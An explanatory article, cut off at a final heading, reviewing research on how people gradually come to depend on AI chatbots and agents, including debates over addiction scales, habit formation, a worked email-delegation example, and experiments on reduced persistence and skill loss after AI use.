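# How people come to depend on AI systems: gradual reliance across ages and roles

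## What counts as depending on an AI system?

A person depends on an AI system when going without it would leave them much worse off than it did before they began to use it. They may lose time, money, confidence or comfort, or the quality of their work may fall. People tend to become dependent through many small decisions over time, often without ever choosing to. Researchers have studied the subject under several names since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they disagree about what to measure and whether "addiction" is the right word for any of it.

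A chatbot answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, which people use for anything from tax questions to wedding speeches. An assistant is much the same technology built into another product, such as an email program that offers to write replies. Companion apps such as Replika give the chatbot a name and a personality, and sell companionship. An *AI agent* takes actions for a user, such as sending messages or booking appointments. Many people also talk about a bad day with a general-purpose chatbot, so *companion use* covers any use of a chatbot for company, friendship or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that.

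### From use to dependence

Suppose Ruth, who manages rental flats for a small agency, pastes a tenant's angry message into a chatbot and asks what the tenant wants. She is using the chatbot but hasn't yet acted on its output. When she sends a reply that it drafted, she relies on it. *Reliance* means acting on an AI system's output, or letting the system do a task, on a given occasion. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) takes this sense of the word from earlier research on automation, which treats reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude. Reliance can be entirely sensible. It becomes *overreliance* when Ruth accepts output that is wrong or unsuited to the task, such as a draft that gives the tenant one month's notice when the lease requires two. This could happen on her first day using the chatbot, before she has formed any habit.

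By spring, Ruth opens the chatbot before she finishes reading a message. This is *default reliance*, which means turning to AI first for a kind of task without deciding each time whether to use it. Her software may encourage this through a *default setting*, which is what a product does unless the user changes it. For example, if her email program puts a suggested reply above every message, writing her own takes an extra click. Much of what she hands over is mental work, such as remembering what she promised to whom or finding a polite way to refuse. Psychologists call using an outside aid to reduce such work *cognitive offloading*. Using a shopping list is another example.

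Suppose the chatbot Ruth uses for her work emails goes down for a week. If she grumbles but writes about as fast as she did a year ago, using it was only a habit. If each reply takes her twice as long as it did before she ever used AI, she depends on it. She could also become dependent without losing any skill, in which case a test of her writing would not detect the dependence. Her employer, seeing how quickly she answers emails, may have given her another sixty flats, raising her load from forty emails a day to ninety, more than she can handle unaided. This is a case of *path dependence*, in which earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder.

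*Problematic use* is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. Ruth would fit this description if she kept chatting past midnight, tried to stop but failed, and came to work exhausted. She might do this with a companion app and never use the drafting tools. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) arranges the terms in a pyramid of severity, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. That seems wrong for the lower two levels, because a person can have either without the other, and Vasiliu's own definition of dependence does not require loss of control or clear impairment.

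### Three ways of measuring it

A person depends on an AI system if going without it is harder now than it was before they started using it. A one-off survey can show at most how hard it is now. Measuring the change takes a *longitudinal study*, which follows the same people over time, and these are rare. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to July 2025 for *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use, most of them one-off surveys.

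The most direct test of dependence is to take the system away and see what happens. Researchers can ask people to work unaided or abstain for a while, or they can study an outage or a product change. When Replika lost its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum wrote of grief, anger and loss, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. The comparison is loose, since people also grieve when a friend moves away. Those who post about a loss are also probably the ones who felt it most. Removal tends to be brief, too, and someone who struggles in the first week might be back to their old speed by the tenth. If someone writes badly without AI, an experimenter still needs to know how well they wrote before they started using it.

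Another method, from economics, is to measure *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. Experimenters can give the question real stakes by actually paying people to go without. The price reflects every drawback of going without that the person thinks of, including ones the researcher did not. But a high price doesn't show that a product is harmful, since people with poor eyesight would want a lot of money to give up their glasses. Ruth's price would combine what she would lose because her skills have faded with what she would lose because the tool is good. It would also depend on what everyone else does. If every rival agency answers within minutes, Ruth would want a lot of money to be the only slow one, even if she and her rivals would all prefer the old pace. This is a *collective trap*, in which each person gains by using a product although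 most would prefer that nobody used it. Ruth's price would be just as high if she loved the product, so the price alone can't show whether she is in a trap.

Questionnaires are the cheapest method and by far the most common. People rate statements about themselves, and the researcher adds up the ratings. Questionnaires can capture behavior that an observer would never see, such as hiding one's use from family, but the totals can be ambiguous. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed individual items and found that one scale combined difficulty in stopping, a feeling that ChatGPT is like an intimate friend, and a preference for ChatGPT when looking for information. A compulsive user, a lonely user and someone who just finds ChatGPT useful for search could all get the same total. Researchers also reuse scales that others validated for a different purpose, so two studies of "AI dependence" may have measured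 different things.

### The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and the word "addiction"

Sen-Chi Yu, Hong-Ren Chen and Yu-Wen Yang published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024, after testing it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. They based it on the criteria for internet gaming disorder, which the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5-TR, lists as a condition that needs more research. Psychiatrists had adapted those criteria from the ones for substance use and gambling. The same features therefore recur from drugs and alcohol to video games to chatbots: preoccupation, distress when unable to use them, a need to use them more, failed attempts to cut down, neglect of other activities, and use to escape a low mood. Neither the DSM-5-TR nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises a chatbot disorder.

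Respondents rate eleven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals run from 11 to 44. Several statements describe being drawn to the chatbot: lingering thoughts about it, opening it unintentionally, spending more and more time on it, continuing despite problems, and turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Others concern harm, such as lost sleep, postponed tasks, lost interest in things the person used to enjoy, and concealment from family, friends or therapists. The remaining two, anxiety or irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, are the classic signs of addiction. Suh and colleagues used most of the scale in a one-year follow-up of 114 adults but left out those two because another questionnaire in the same survey already covered them.

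In the Taiwanese sample, scores rose with time spent on ChatGPT, with depression and with psychological distress, but most scores were very low. The median was 13, so at least half the sample strongly disagreed with nine or more of the eleven statements. Nine in ten people scored about 26 or less, below the midpoint of 27.5. The link with depression is therefore mostly among people who reject nearly every statement.

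The eleven answers may also not belong in one total. In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) gave a translation to 301 adults and tested how well a single underlying quantity could explain their answers. The fit was poor. The comparative fit index was 0.82, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and an error measure was 0.178, where they usually want less than 0.08. Tiring and İslamoğlu still judge the scale valid, partly because its scores rise with those on another AI dependence questionnaire. This is weak support because that questionnaire also takes its criteria from the DSM.

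Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that research on chatbots had not provided it. They do not count intensive use alone as addiction. They see a familiar pattern in which a new technology spreads fast, alarm follows, and researchers turn an everyday behaviour into a disorder, which is likely to lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation. Vasiliu, who is more inclined to worry about chatbots, concedes that it is circular to base a questionnaire on addiction criteria and then cite the answers as proof of addiction. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about social media questionnaires,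 which also rest on substance-use criteria and produce a single total score.

Suh and colleagues reply that the scale's link with depression and distress is evidence that it captures more than frequency of use. The scale's content does go beyond frequency, since none of its eleven statements simply asks how often a person uses ChatGPT. But the link does little to answer the objection, because depressed people have more helplessness and anxiety to relieve and so will agree more readily with the statement about relieving them, regardless of how the chatbot has affected them. A link measured on one occasion also cannot show which came first.

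Better evidence for the worried side comes from people who do report lost control or impairment. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who built five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them while his sleep and work suffered. He improved within ten days after he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, which Vasiliu also reports, 65.8% had tried and failed to cut down. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a university news article on research from 2026, describes people whose chatbot use affects their daily lives. So some users probably meet the objectors' conditions, but their number is unknown, and a high questionnaire score is not enough to identify them. Although the two sides use different terms, their criteria overlap, because Vasiliu's provisional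 test for problematic use also checks for loss of control and impaired functioning.

### What young adults mean by dependence

Scales derived from addiction research may also miss people who would readily call themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, August 2026) reports an online survey, run between June and August 2025, of 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Participants described in their own words what AI dependence is and which behaviours go with it, said whether they felt dependent or knew someone who was, and then rated statements from existing scales. Two researchers independently coded each set of written answers, and the team settled the themes together.

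Seventy-four participants agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent. They used chatbots several times a day, while the other 216 used them several times a week, and they more often said that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. Milton and colleagues contrast this with laws in some US states that require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. However, only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for company, so most of them are not the users these laws are meant for.

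The typical (median) ratings on the borrowed statements were low even among those who called themselves dependent:

| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) | Self-described dependent | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relies too much on chatbots | 2 | 1 |
| Feels uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 2 | 1 |
| Finds use difficult to control | 1 | 1 |
| Has tried to cut down and failed | 1 | 1 |
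| Use interferes with school, work or social life | 1 | 1 |

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match what young adults experience. But the scales may measure problematic use reasonably well, and these participants may have been describing something different, much closer to Ruth and her ninety emails.

Participants' written answers fit that reading. The researchers found three things that participants thought made a person dependent. The first was chronic use, which meant turning to a chatbot first and for everything, from fact-checking to restaurants. The second was efficiency. Participants used chatbots to get through dull or repetitive tasks faster, and some noticed that their own part in the work had changed. One programmer now mostly reviewed code instead of writing it, and felt that hours of unaided effort brought little reward in a fast-paced world. The third was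 delegation, by which Milton and colleagues mean handing over the thinking itself. Some participants let a chatbot do coursework that they knew they would learn nothing from, and got better grades. One felt unable to make a decision without consulting a chatbot first. Others used one to calm down or to work out what they were feeling.

Participants thought they were losing ability as a result. Several said they now asked the chatbot before trying to think, and some had begun to doubt what they could do alone. One said, "maybe I don't actually have as many skills as I think I do". Another knew it was possible to learn without a chatbot but found a new problem far more intimidating without one.

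The study admitted only regular users, so its sample does not represent young Americans in general, and 74 out of 290 is not an estimate of how common dependence is. Participants also judged themselves by their own definitions of dependence, so the 74 may not all have meant the same thing. The programmer reported that their coding skills had begun to atrophy as they spent less time writing code. Milton and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, so this could be a real decline or a loss of confidence.

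## How do small convenient choices turn into a default?

Ruth can give up writing her own emails without ever deciding to, if she finds the chatbot a little less trouble each time. The usual explanation for how this leads to dependence is a loop. Handing over one email saves some effort. If she does the same whenever an awkward message arrives, such messages become a cue, and she opens the chatbot without thinking. She then writes fewer emails herself, gets slower for lack of practice, and has a stronger reason to hand over the next one.

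Any step in that loop could fail. The saving might not be real, for instance, or Ruth might write just as well after a year of not writing.

### The loop in numbers

The numbers and the shape of the curve in this example are illustrative. Suppose Ruth gets 20 awkward emails a week. Answering one takes her 4 minutes with AI and, before she has delegated any, 5 minutes alone. After she has delegated n of them, answering one alone takes 10 − 5 × 0.995ⁿ minutes. Her time alone rises quickly at first, then levels off towards 10 minutes, the time she would take with no practice at all.

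| Emails delegated so far | Minutes per email alone | Minutes per email with AI | Extra minutes for a week of 20 emails without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | about 7.0 | 4 | about 59 |
| 300 | about 8.9 | 4 | about 98 |

After 15 weeks, Ruth has become dependent on AI, because going without it would now add almost 5 minutes to each email, up from 1 minute at the start. Nothing in her working day would have warned her, since every email took her 4 minutes instead of 5. The chatbot even seems to have improved, because it saves her more time than it used to, but she is still only 1 minute an email faster than she was before she started using it.

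Suppose the product gets worse and an email takes 6 minutes with it. A beginner who needs 5 minutes alone would quit, but Ruth, who needs 8.9, would stay. For any single email she would be right to, because the product is still faster than writing alone, yet she would be slower than before she started using AI. Her time alone already passes 6 minutes in the third week, after 45 delegated emails.

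She could still stop using the chatbot and wait for her speed to return. If each email she writes herself restores speed at the same rate as each delegated one reduced it, she would be slower than the chatbot, which takes 6 minutes per email, for about 14 weeks. She would lose about five hours in that time and need about 38 weeks to come out ahead. Someone who picks the faster option for each email would never accept the initial loss.

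The example depends heavily on how much speed people lose. If Ruth's time alone levelled off at 5.5 minutes, she would stop using the chatbot as soon as it took 6. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had AI solve problems for them gave up more readily when they later worked without it. This is some evidence that delegation affects unaided work, but the numbers in Ruth's curve don't come from any experiment.

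### Does one use lead to the next?

The psychologists Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin tested this with internet searches. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google...* (2016) describes an experiment that began with hard trivia questions, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution. One group answered from memory and another looked up the answers online. Everyone then got easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, and could choose whether to use Google.

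People who had searched for answers to hard questions were more likely to search for answers to easy ones, even when this meant getting up from a sofa to use an old, slow iPod. They also spent less time trying to remember before they searched, according to Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, a press release from the journal's publisher. Thirty per cent of them did not try to answer even one easy question from memory.

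In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 592 American adults to do two short tasks with AI, do two alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with a chatbot available. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, against 27.7% for those who had worked alone. People who had only filled in the questionnaire used AI about as often as those who had worked alone, so the gap arose because using AI made people more likely to use it again.

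That is good evidence for a carry-over of a few minutes, but not for a lasting change, because the experiment ended after one session and Yu and colleagues accept that simple inertia could explain the result. The participants were also online workers with little at stake in their answers, so someone who asks a chatbot to add 27 and 56 for a survey may not do so at a shop counter.

In another study, Yu and colleagues checked whether AI saves people time. People expected it to save 55.7 seconds on a task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easy versions of the tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it. People spent much of the time writing the request, although 41% of requests were just the task instructions, copied and pasted.

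AI does seem to reduce mental effort on simple tasks. Yu and colleagues say it saves no meaningful time or effort on them, partly because people who chose AI reported slightly more effort than people who didn't. But those people may have chosen AI for the tasks they found hard. When the researchers randomly assigned people to use AI or not, AI lowered the average effort rating from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, about two-thirds of the 0.90-point drop people had expected. The first link in the loop therefore seems to hold if "saves effort" means that the task feels easier, but often fails if it means that the task gets done sooner.

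People also seem to underestimate how often they will make this choice. One group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a separate group given the chatbot used it for 47%. For easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Using AI did not correct people's beliefs about speed either. Those who had just used it were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

### How long does a habit take to form?

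A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same setting until the setting alone prompts it. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, followed this process in 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students. Each picked something healthy, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner, and tried to do it every day for 84 days. They regularly rated how automatic it had become, using statements such as "I do without thinking".

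The researchers fitted the curve y = a − b × e⁻ᶜˣ to the ratings of each of the 82 volunteers with enough data. Here y is how automatic the action feels on day x, a is the level at which it stops rising, b is the size of the climb and c is its speed. The curve has the same shape as Ruth's, with large early steps and smaller later ones. It fitted 39 of the 82 volunteers well. Those it fitted poorly had mostly been less consistent.

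Among the 39, the median time to get 95% of the way to the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The study lasted 84 days, so the longer times are projections. At the median speed, though, half of the increase takes less than 17 days. Missing one day lowered the rating by only 0.29 points on a 42-point scale, with no lasting effect, so an occasional day without AI probably wouldn't stop a habit from forming.

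It is hard to say how far these figures apply to Ruth. The volunteers wanted their habits and performed them once a day. Ruth never set out to form one, and she gets about four awkward emails each working day. If repetitions matter more than days, her habit could form faster. But complicated actions may take longer. Exercise took a median of 91 days to become nearly automatic, compared with 59 for drinking and 65 for eating, although that difference could be chance. Opening a chatbot is simpler than explaining a dispute over a deposit, so opening it probably becomes automatic first, while Ruth still thinks about what to type.

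Some chatbot users describe small choices turning into a default. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI for emotional support, one participant said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically", with little thought about the subject.

Chat records suggest that people also settle quickly into ways of asking. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Users settled on their typical phrasing within a handful of conversations, and wording from those early conversations came back 5 to 50 times more often than it otherwise would have. The records don't show whether people had begun to turn to AI first. Users who varied their phrasing more at the start tended to stay longer, so the records don't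 suggest that a fixed routine is what keeps people either. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again.

Habit may matter less than the loop suggests. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, argues that habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping up a new behaviour in everyday life. The email example doesn't require it. If Ruth weighed up every email afresh, she would still choose AI each time because it would still be quicker. Habit would stop her comparing, so she might not notice if the chatbot ever took 9 minutes, which would otherwise be enough to make her leave.

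### Drafting

Writing is the clearest case of the loop because people can hand it over in parts. Ruth might begin by writing a reply herself and asking the chatbot to make it more polite. She still works out her position and finds most of the words. Later she types a few notes ("can't fix boiler before Thursday, offer heaters") and lets the chatbot write the draft. She has stopped practising the wording but still decides what to offer. Finally she pastes in the tenant's message and types "reply to this". Now whether she offers heaters depends on the chatbot's draft, unless she stops to reconsider. Each change is tempting because it removes a step that has come to feel unnecessary. For example, she sees little reason to write full sentences when the chatbot is going to rewrite them anyway.

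Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, found this whole range among students. They interviewed twelve students at North American universities about their messages over the previous six months, and based the paper on a preliminary analysis of six of the interviews. The students described five roles for AI: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. A corrector checks spelling and grammar, while a deliberator works out what to say and writes the message. The interviews show that students use AI in all these ways, but they don't show any one student moving from lighter to heavier uses, so Ruth's progress from polishing to "reply to this" is plausible but unproven.

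Ren and Cho compared writing an email to an instructor with and without AI to see what changes when students rely on it heavily. A student writing alone who isn't sure of the right tone looks for an example, such as an old email or a friend's message, and learns something from it. A student who dislikes a sentence in an AI draft just cuts it. None of the students who let AI write a message reworked it as a whole. If the instructor replies warmly, the student who wrote alone gains some confidence as a writer, while the student who used AI learns that the chatbot writes good emails.

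Ren and Cho conclude that students who lack confidence delegate messages to AI, miss the practice that would have built their confidence, and so delegate the next message too. Their interviews support only the first step, since students named doubt about their writing as a reason for using AI. Ren and Cho acknowledge that the rest is inference, but researchers could test it. If it is correct, heavy delegators should still recognise a good professional email but become less able to write one.

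They also explain why a better-designed tool might not help. A tool that asked students to try first would benefit them over many messages, but students choose a tool one message at a time, and at that moment a finished email is always more attractive. Ruth faces the same problem when she considers quitting.

The effect of handing messages to AI depends largely on which messages people hand over. Ren and Cho's students used AI most where they felt they had most to lose. They reported using it for 62 of the 80 combinations of recipient and channel that involved teaching or administrative staff, but only 6 of the 30 that involved other students. Some of the writers interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) instead used it for work that mattered less to them. One gave AI "almost all the work" on unimportant emails, and another was happy to leave it grammar and spelling, which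 they saw as menial tasks. These writers saved their effort for work they cared about and lost little practice that they wanted, while the students avoided the kind of writing they had yet to learn.

### Scheduling

Scheduling is different, because most people don't get much worse at it. It is tedious rather than difficult, and it takes a lot of time. According to figures cited in *PEARL* (2026), which describes an AI system for resolving meeting conflicts, 43% of professionals spend at least three hours a week arranging meetings. Those figures come from companies that sell scheduling software, so they may be high.

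By late 2026, Google offered AI tools for every stage from suggesting an action to taking it. Google Chat, its workplace messaging service, proposes meeting times and attendees and books the meeting with one click (GadgetBond, *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini*, 2026). With more access, Google's assistants can monitor a user's calendar and inbox, which Espósito recommends in *5 clever ways Gemini can automate everyday tasks* (2026). In November, Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) that Gemini would carry out tasks for free for users in six countries.

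Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes how Woodward, a Google vice president, asked Gemini to book a service for the family car. Gemini found the two nearest dealerships, phoned both at once, waited on hold, booked a slot and put it in the calendar, all in under five minutes. For such tasks, it can use a user's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards.

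If Gemini vanished the next day, Woodward could still phone a dealership. The rising curve in the email example hardly applies here, but going without an agent can become harder in other ways. When Ruth picks from suggested times, she still looks at her week. She has less reason to look once an assistant checks her calendar for clashes. Once it also books for her, her calendar fills with appointments she didn't make, and she may not know why the plumber is coming on Tuesday rather than Monday.

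The agent may also learn from her. *PEARL* recommends that scheduling agents infer a person's preferences from past decisions, so they can resolve conflicts as that person would. After a year, Ruth's agent might have learned that she never books viewings on Friday afternoons, and a new agent would have to learn her preferences from scratch. This would be path dependence without any loss of skill. It would also tie her to one product, whereas if she lost writing speed, she would only need some chatbot. All this follows from how such agents work, but none of these accounts of products measures the effects on users.

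People don't have to reach full delegation gradually, either. Newsroom America describes a switch on Gemini's home screen that changes it from chatting to carrying out tasks, and a new user could use it on the first day. Studies of actual use are needed to show whether people do widen an agent's permissions over time.

### Decisions that don't seem to be about AI

Small choices can also lead people who have stopped drinking to start again. According to *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999), some relapses follow a series of "apparently irrelevant decisions", which each seem harmless but together put the person in a situation where drinking is very likely. For example, an abstinent drinker might buy a bottle of liquor in case guests drop in. One hypothesis in the paper is that such decisions let people drink without accepting responsibility, because they can say nobody could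 expect them to resist with a bottle in the house.

Mishali and Ezra (*AI & Society*, 2026) apply relapse prevention theory to AI. They propose that people who are overloaded or uncertain hand over small pieces of thinking and self-regulation, each time for a sensible reason, until they are less present in their own work. They call this absorption, and distinguish it from addiction and loss of control. They advise people to notice the small delegations rather than abstain. Their model is conceptual and meant to suggest hypotheses, so they offer no evidence that absorption happens.

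The comparison with relapse is weak in one respect, because Ruth, unlike an abstinent drinker, has made no resolution about AI and has nothing to relapse into. Her choices can also be explained without a hidden wish, because the chatbot really is less trouble.

But the idea of an apparently irrelevant decision adds to the loop a kind of choice we would miss if we looked only at how someone uses a chatbot. When Ruth takes on the extra sixty flats, she thinks about the pay and how easily she is keeping up, not about AI. Yet accepting them could do more to make her dependent than delegating hundreds of emails.

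In *'AI gravity' is pulling you toward dependency. Here's how to push back*, Stackpole reports MIT professor Eric So's explanation of why people keep handing more thinking to AI. Besides the wish to save mental energy, So cites pressure to succeed and competition with peers whose AI use is hard to detect.

*The Comfort Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models how ability changes when someone delegates a share d of a skill each day and deliberately practises a share g. With 3% delegation and 1% practice, ability settles at about 25% of its peak, and doubling the practice still leaves it below half. One rule that produces these results is that ability falls each day by d times its current level and recovers by g times its distance from the peak. The loss and recovery balance when ability is g / (g + d) of its peak, which is 25% with 1% practice and 40% with 2%.

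The model behind these alarming figures is hard to accept as it stands. If ability does change by that rule, half of the fall happens within 17 days, and Ruth would lose more than a third of her ability in under three weeks by handing over three emails in every hundred. The result is so extreme because the model counts only deliberate practice, which means the 97 emails she writes herself don't help maintain her ability. The final level also depends only on the ratio of practice to delegation, so someone who delegated 0.03% and practised 0.01% would end up at 25% too, although it would take much longer.

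According to the post, its model is deliberately simplified, and the direction of change is more certain than the rates. The post's useful point is that practice can offset delegation. If Ruth wrote every second email herself and regained speed each time at the rate assumed earlier, the time she needed to write one without AI would level off at about 7.5 minutes instead of 10.

### Is this just specialisation?

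When Ruth's boiler breaks, she calls a plumber, and nobody worries that she has lost the ability to repair it herself. On this view, delegating to AI is the same ordinary division of labour, and getting worse at delegated tasks is a normal trade-off for getting more done.

People have long treated knowledge this way. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, in *Google effects on memory* (2011), found that when people expected to be able to look something up later, they remembered less of the information and more about where to find it. Sparrow told Scientific American that this is not so different from asking a friend, as people might have done before the internet. A later replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, did not confirm a different result from the 2011 paper, that hard questions make people think of computers. Storm also thinks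 that relying on the internet may not be bad when accuracy matters, because participants in the trivia experiments got more answers right when they searched.

The email example partly supports this view. After 300 delegated emails, Ruth has saved 300 minutes. If the chatbot then fails for a week, her 20 emails take about 78 minutes longer than if she had never used AI, so she is dependent but still well ahead. Only a lasting decline in the chatbot would reverse this. If it took 6 minutes per email from then on, she would lose a minute per email compared with her old speed, and her savings would be gone after another 15 weeks. Even then, she could switch to a rival that still took 4 minutes. Depending on AI for drafting can therefore be worthwhile as long as good chatbots remain available, even if someone struggles during a week without one.

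The specialisation view also assumes that people delegate when that takes less time or effort than doing the task themselves. Yu and colleagues found that people often misjudge this, at least for small tasks. Their participants lost only seconds by using AI for easy tasks, but the mistake would matter more if people also made it with longer work, which the experiments did not test.

A bigger difference from relying on the plumber is that Ruth can easily tell whether her boiler works, but to check an AI draft she may need some of the knowledge she has stopped using. If Ren and Cho's prediction is right, she will still recognise a courteous, professional email long after she has become slow at writing one. But a courteous email can give the wrong notice period, and she will catch that only if she still knows what the lease requires.

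## Does relying on AI make it harder to do the task alone?

In the short run, it often does. In several randomised experiments, people who had just used AI did worse without it than people who had worked alone throughout. It is much less clear whether months of use weaken a skill that someone already has. The most direct evidence comes from doctors, and the two main studies have conflicting results. The answer matters for the loop described earlier, which assumes that people get worse at what they delegate.

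### Why someone might do badly without AI

A student who always had AI solve equations may never have learned to solve them, and would then need teaching. A doctor who learned to spot growths years ago may have lost the skill through lack of practice, and would need to practice again. Researchers call this loss *deskilling*, and *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for skills that a person once had. Other people may still have all their old ability but put in less effort because working without AI has come to feel tedious, and they may only need a good reason to try.

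Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single test taken without AI. They need to test people before and after they use AI, and compare them with similar people who did the same work without it. If both groups improve but the AI users improve less, the AI users have missed some learning. If the AI users fall below their own earlier scores while the others hold steady, they have lost either skill or motivation. Paying participants for correct answers helps separate those two, as does testing them again after a break, because a break is more likely to relieve boredom than to restore a lost skill. None of the studies below does all of this.

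### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published in April 2026 by Grace Liu and four colleagues, reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned people to solve problems alone or with the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. People could skip any problem.

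| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. As a result, they kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the comparison group, so the comparison group probably lost more of its weakest people. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough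 to be due to chance.

Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment. Even if the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, it would have stayed 8, 3 and 6 points behind. So the AI group also made more mistakes, either because they had practised less or because they were taking less care. Lost skill is the least likely explanation, because adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Low effort is a strong candidate in the fraction experiments, because the researchers told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers.

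How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But people chose how to use the chatbot. The 12% who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the comparison group, though the chatbot can't have helped them. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems at the start. The people who asked for hints may have differed in the same way.

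In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid people for correct answers and found a milder effect. They gave 124 American graduates logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal an object's position. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one AI group and 0.18 in the other.

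In the final round, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. All the groups had become faster or more accurate since the start, but the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32 with cheap help and by 1.95 without any. The group with cheap help seems to have learned less rather than lost skill, although the difference in improvement passes only a lenient statistical test. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while how often they asked made no clear difference.

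### Four weeks of checking news with a chatbot

Both of those studies lasted about an hour or less. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 British and American adults for four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

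People were on average 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than before the discussion. When they judged new items alone right afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, entirely because they got worse at spotting fakes.

People's judgements at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because nobody had used the chatbot yet that day. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2, so the study neither shows nor rules out a lasting loss. Rani and colleagues think the steeper decline after the chats came at least partly from short-term dependency or tiredness.

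Even that decline may have had little to do with AI. The study had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also points out. People in such a group might also have become bored and careless by the third session. Participants did express agreement with the chatbot more often as the weeks went by, but this may have been sensible, since the researchers had removed the news items it got wrong.

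Rani and colleagues also classed 14 of the 67 participants (21%) as "dependency developers", people who moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. They based this on written answers about how participants thought and whether the AI had taught them anything, not on test scores. Their main example of growing dependence is participant 48, who wrote in week 4 of being "fairly passive in this process". But the paper also quotes the same answers from this participant to illustrate "growing skeptics", who were distancing themselves from the AI. Because the categories are unreliable, the 21% is a weak basis for estimating how many people become dependent.

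### Skills that people never learn

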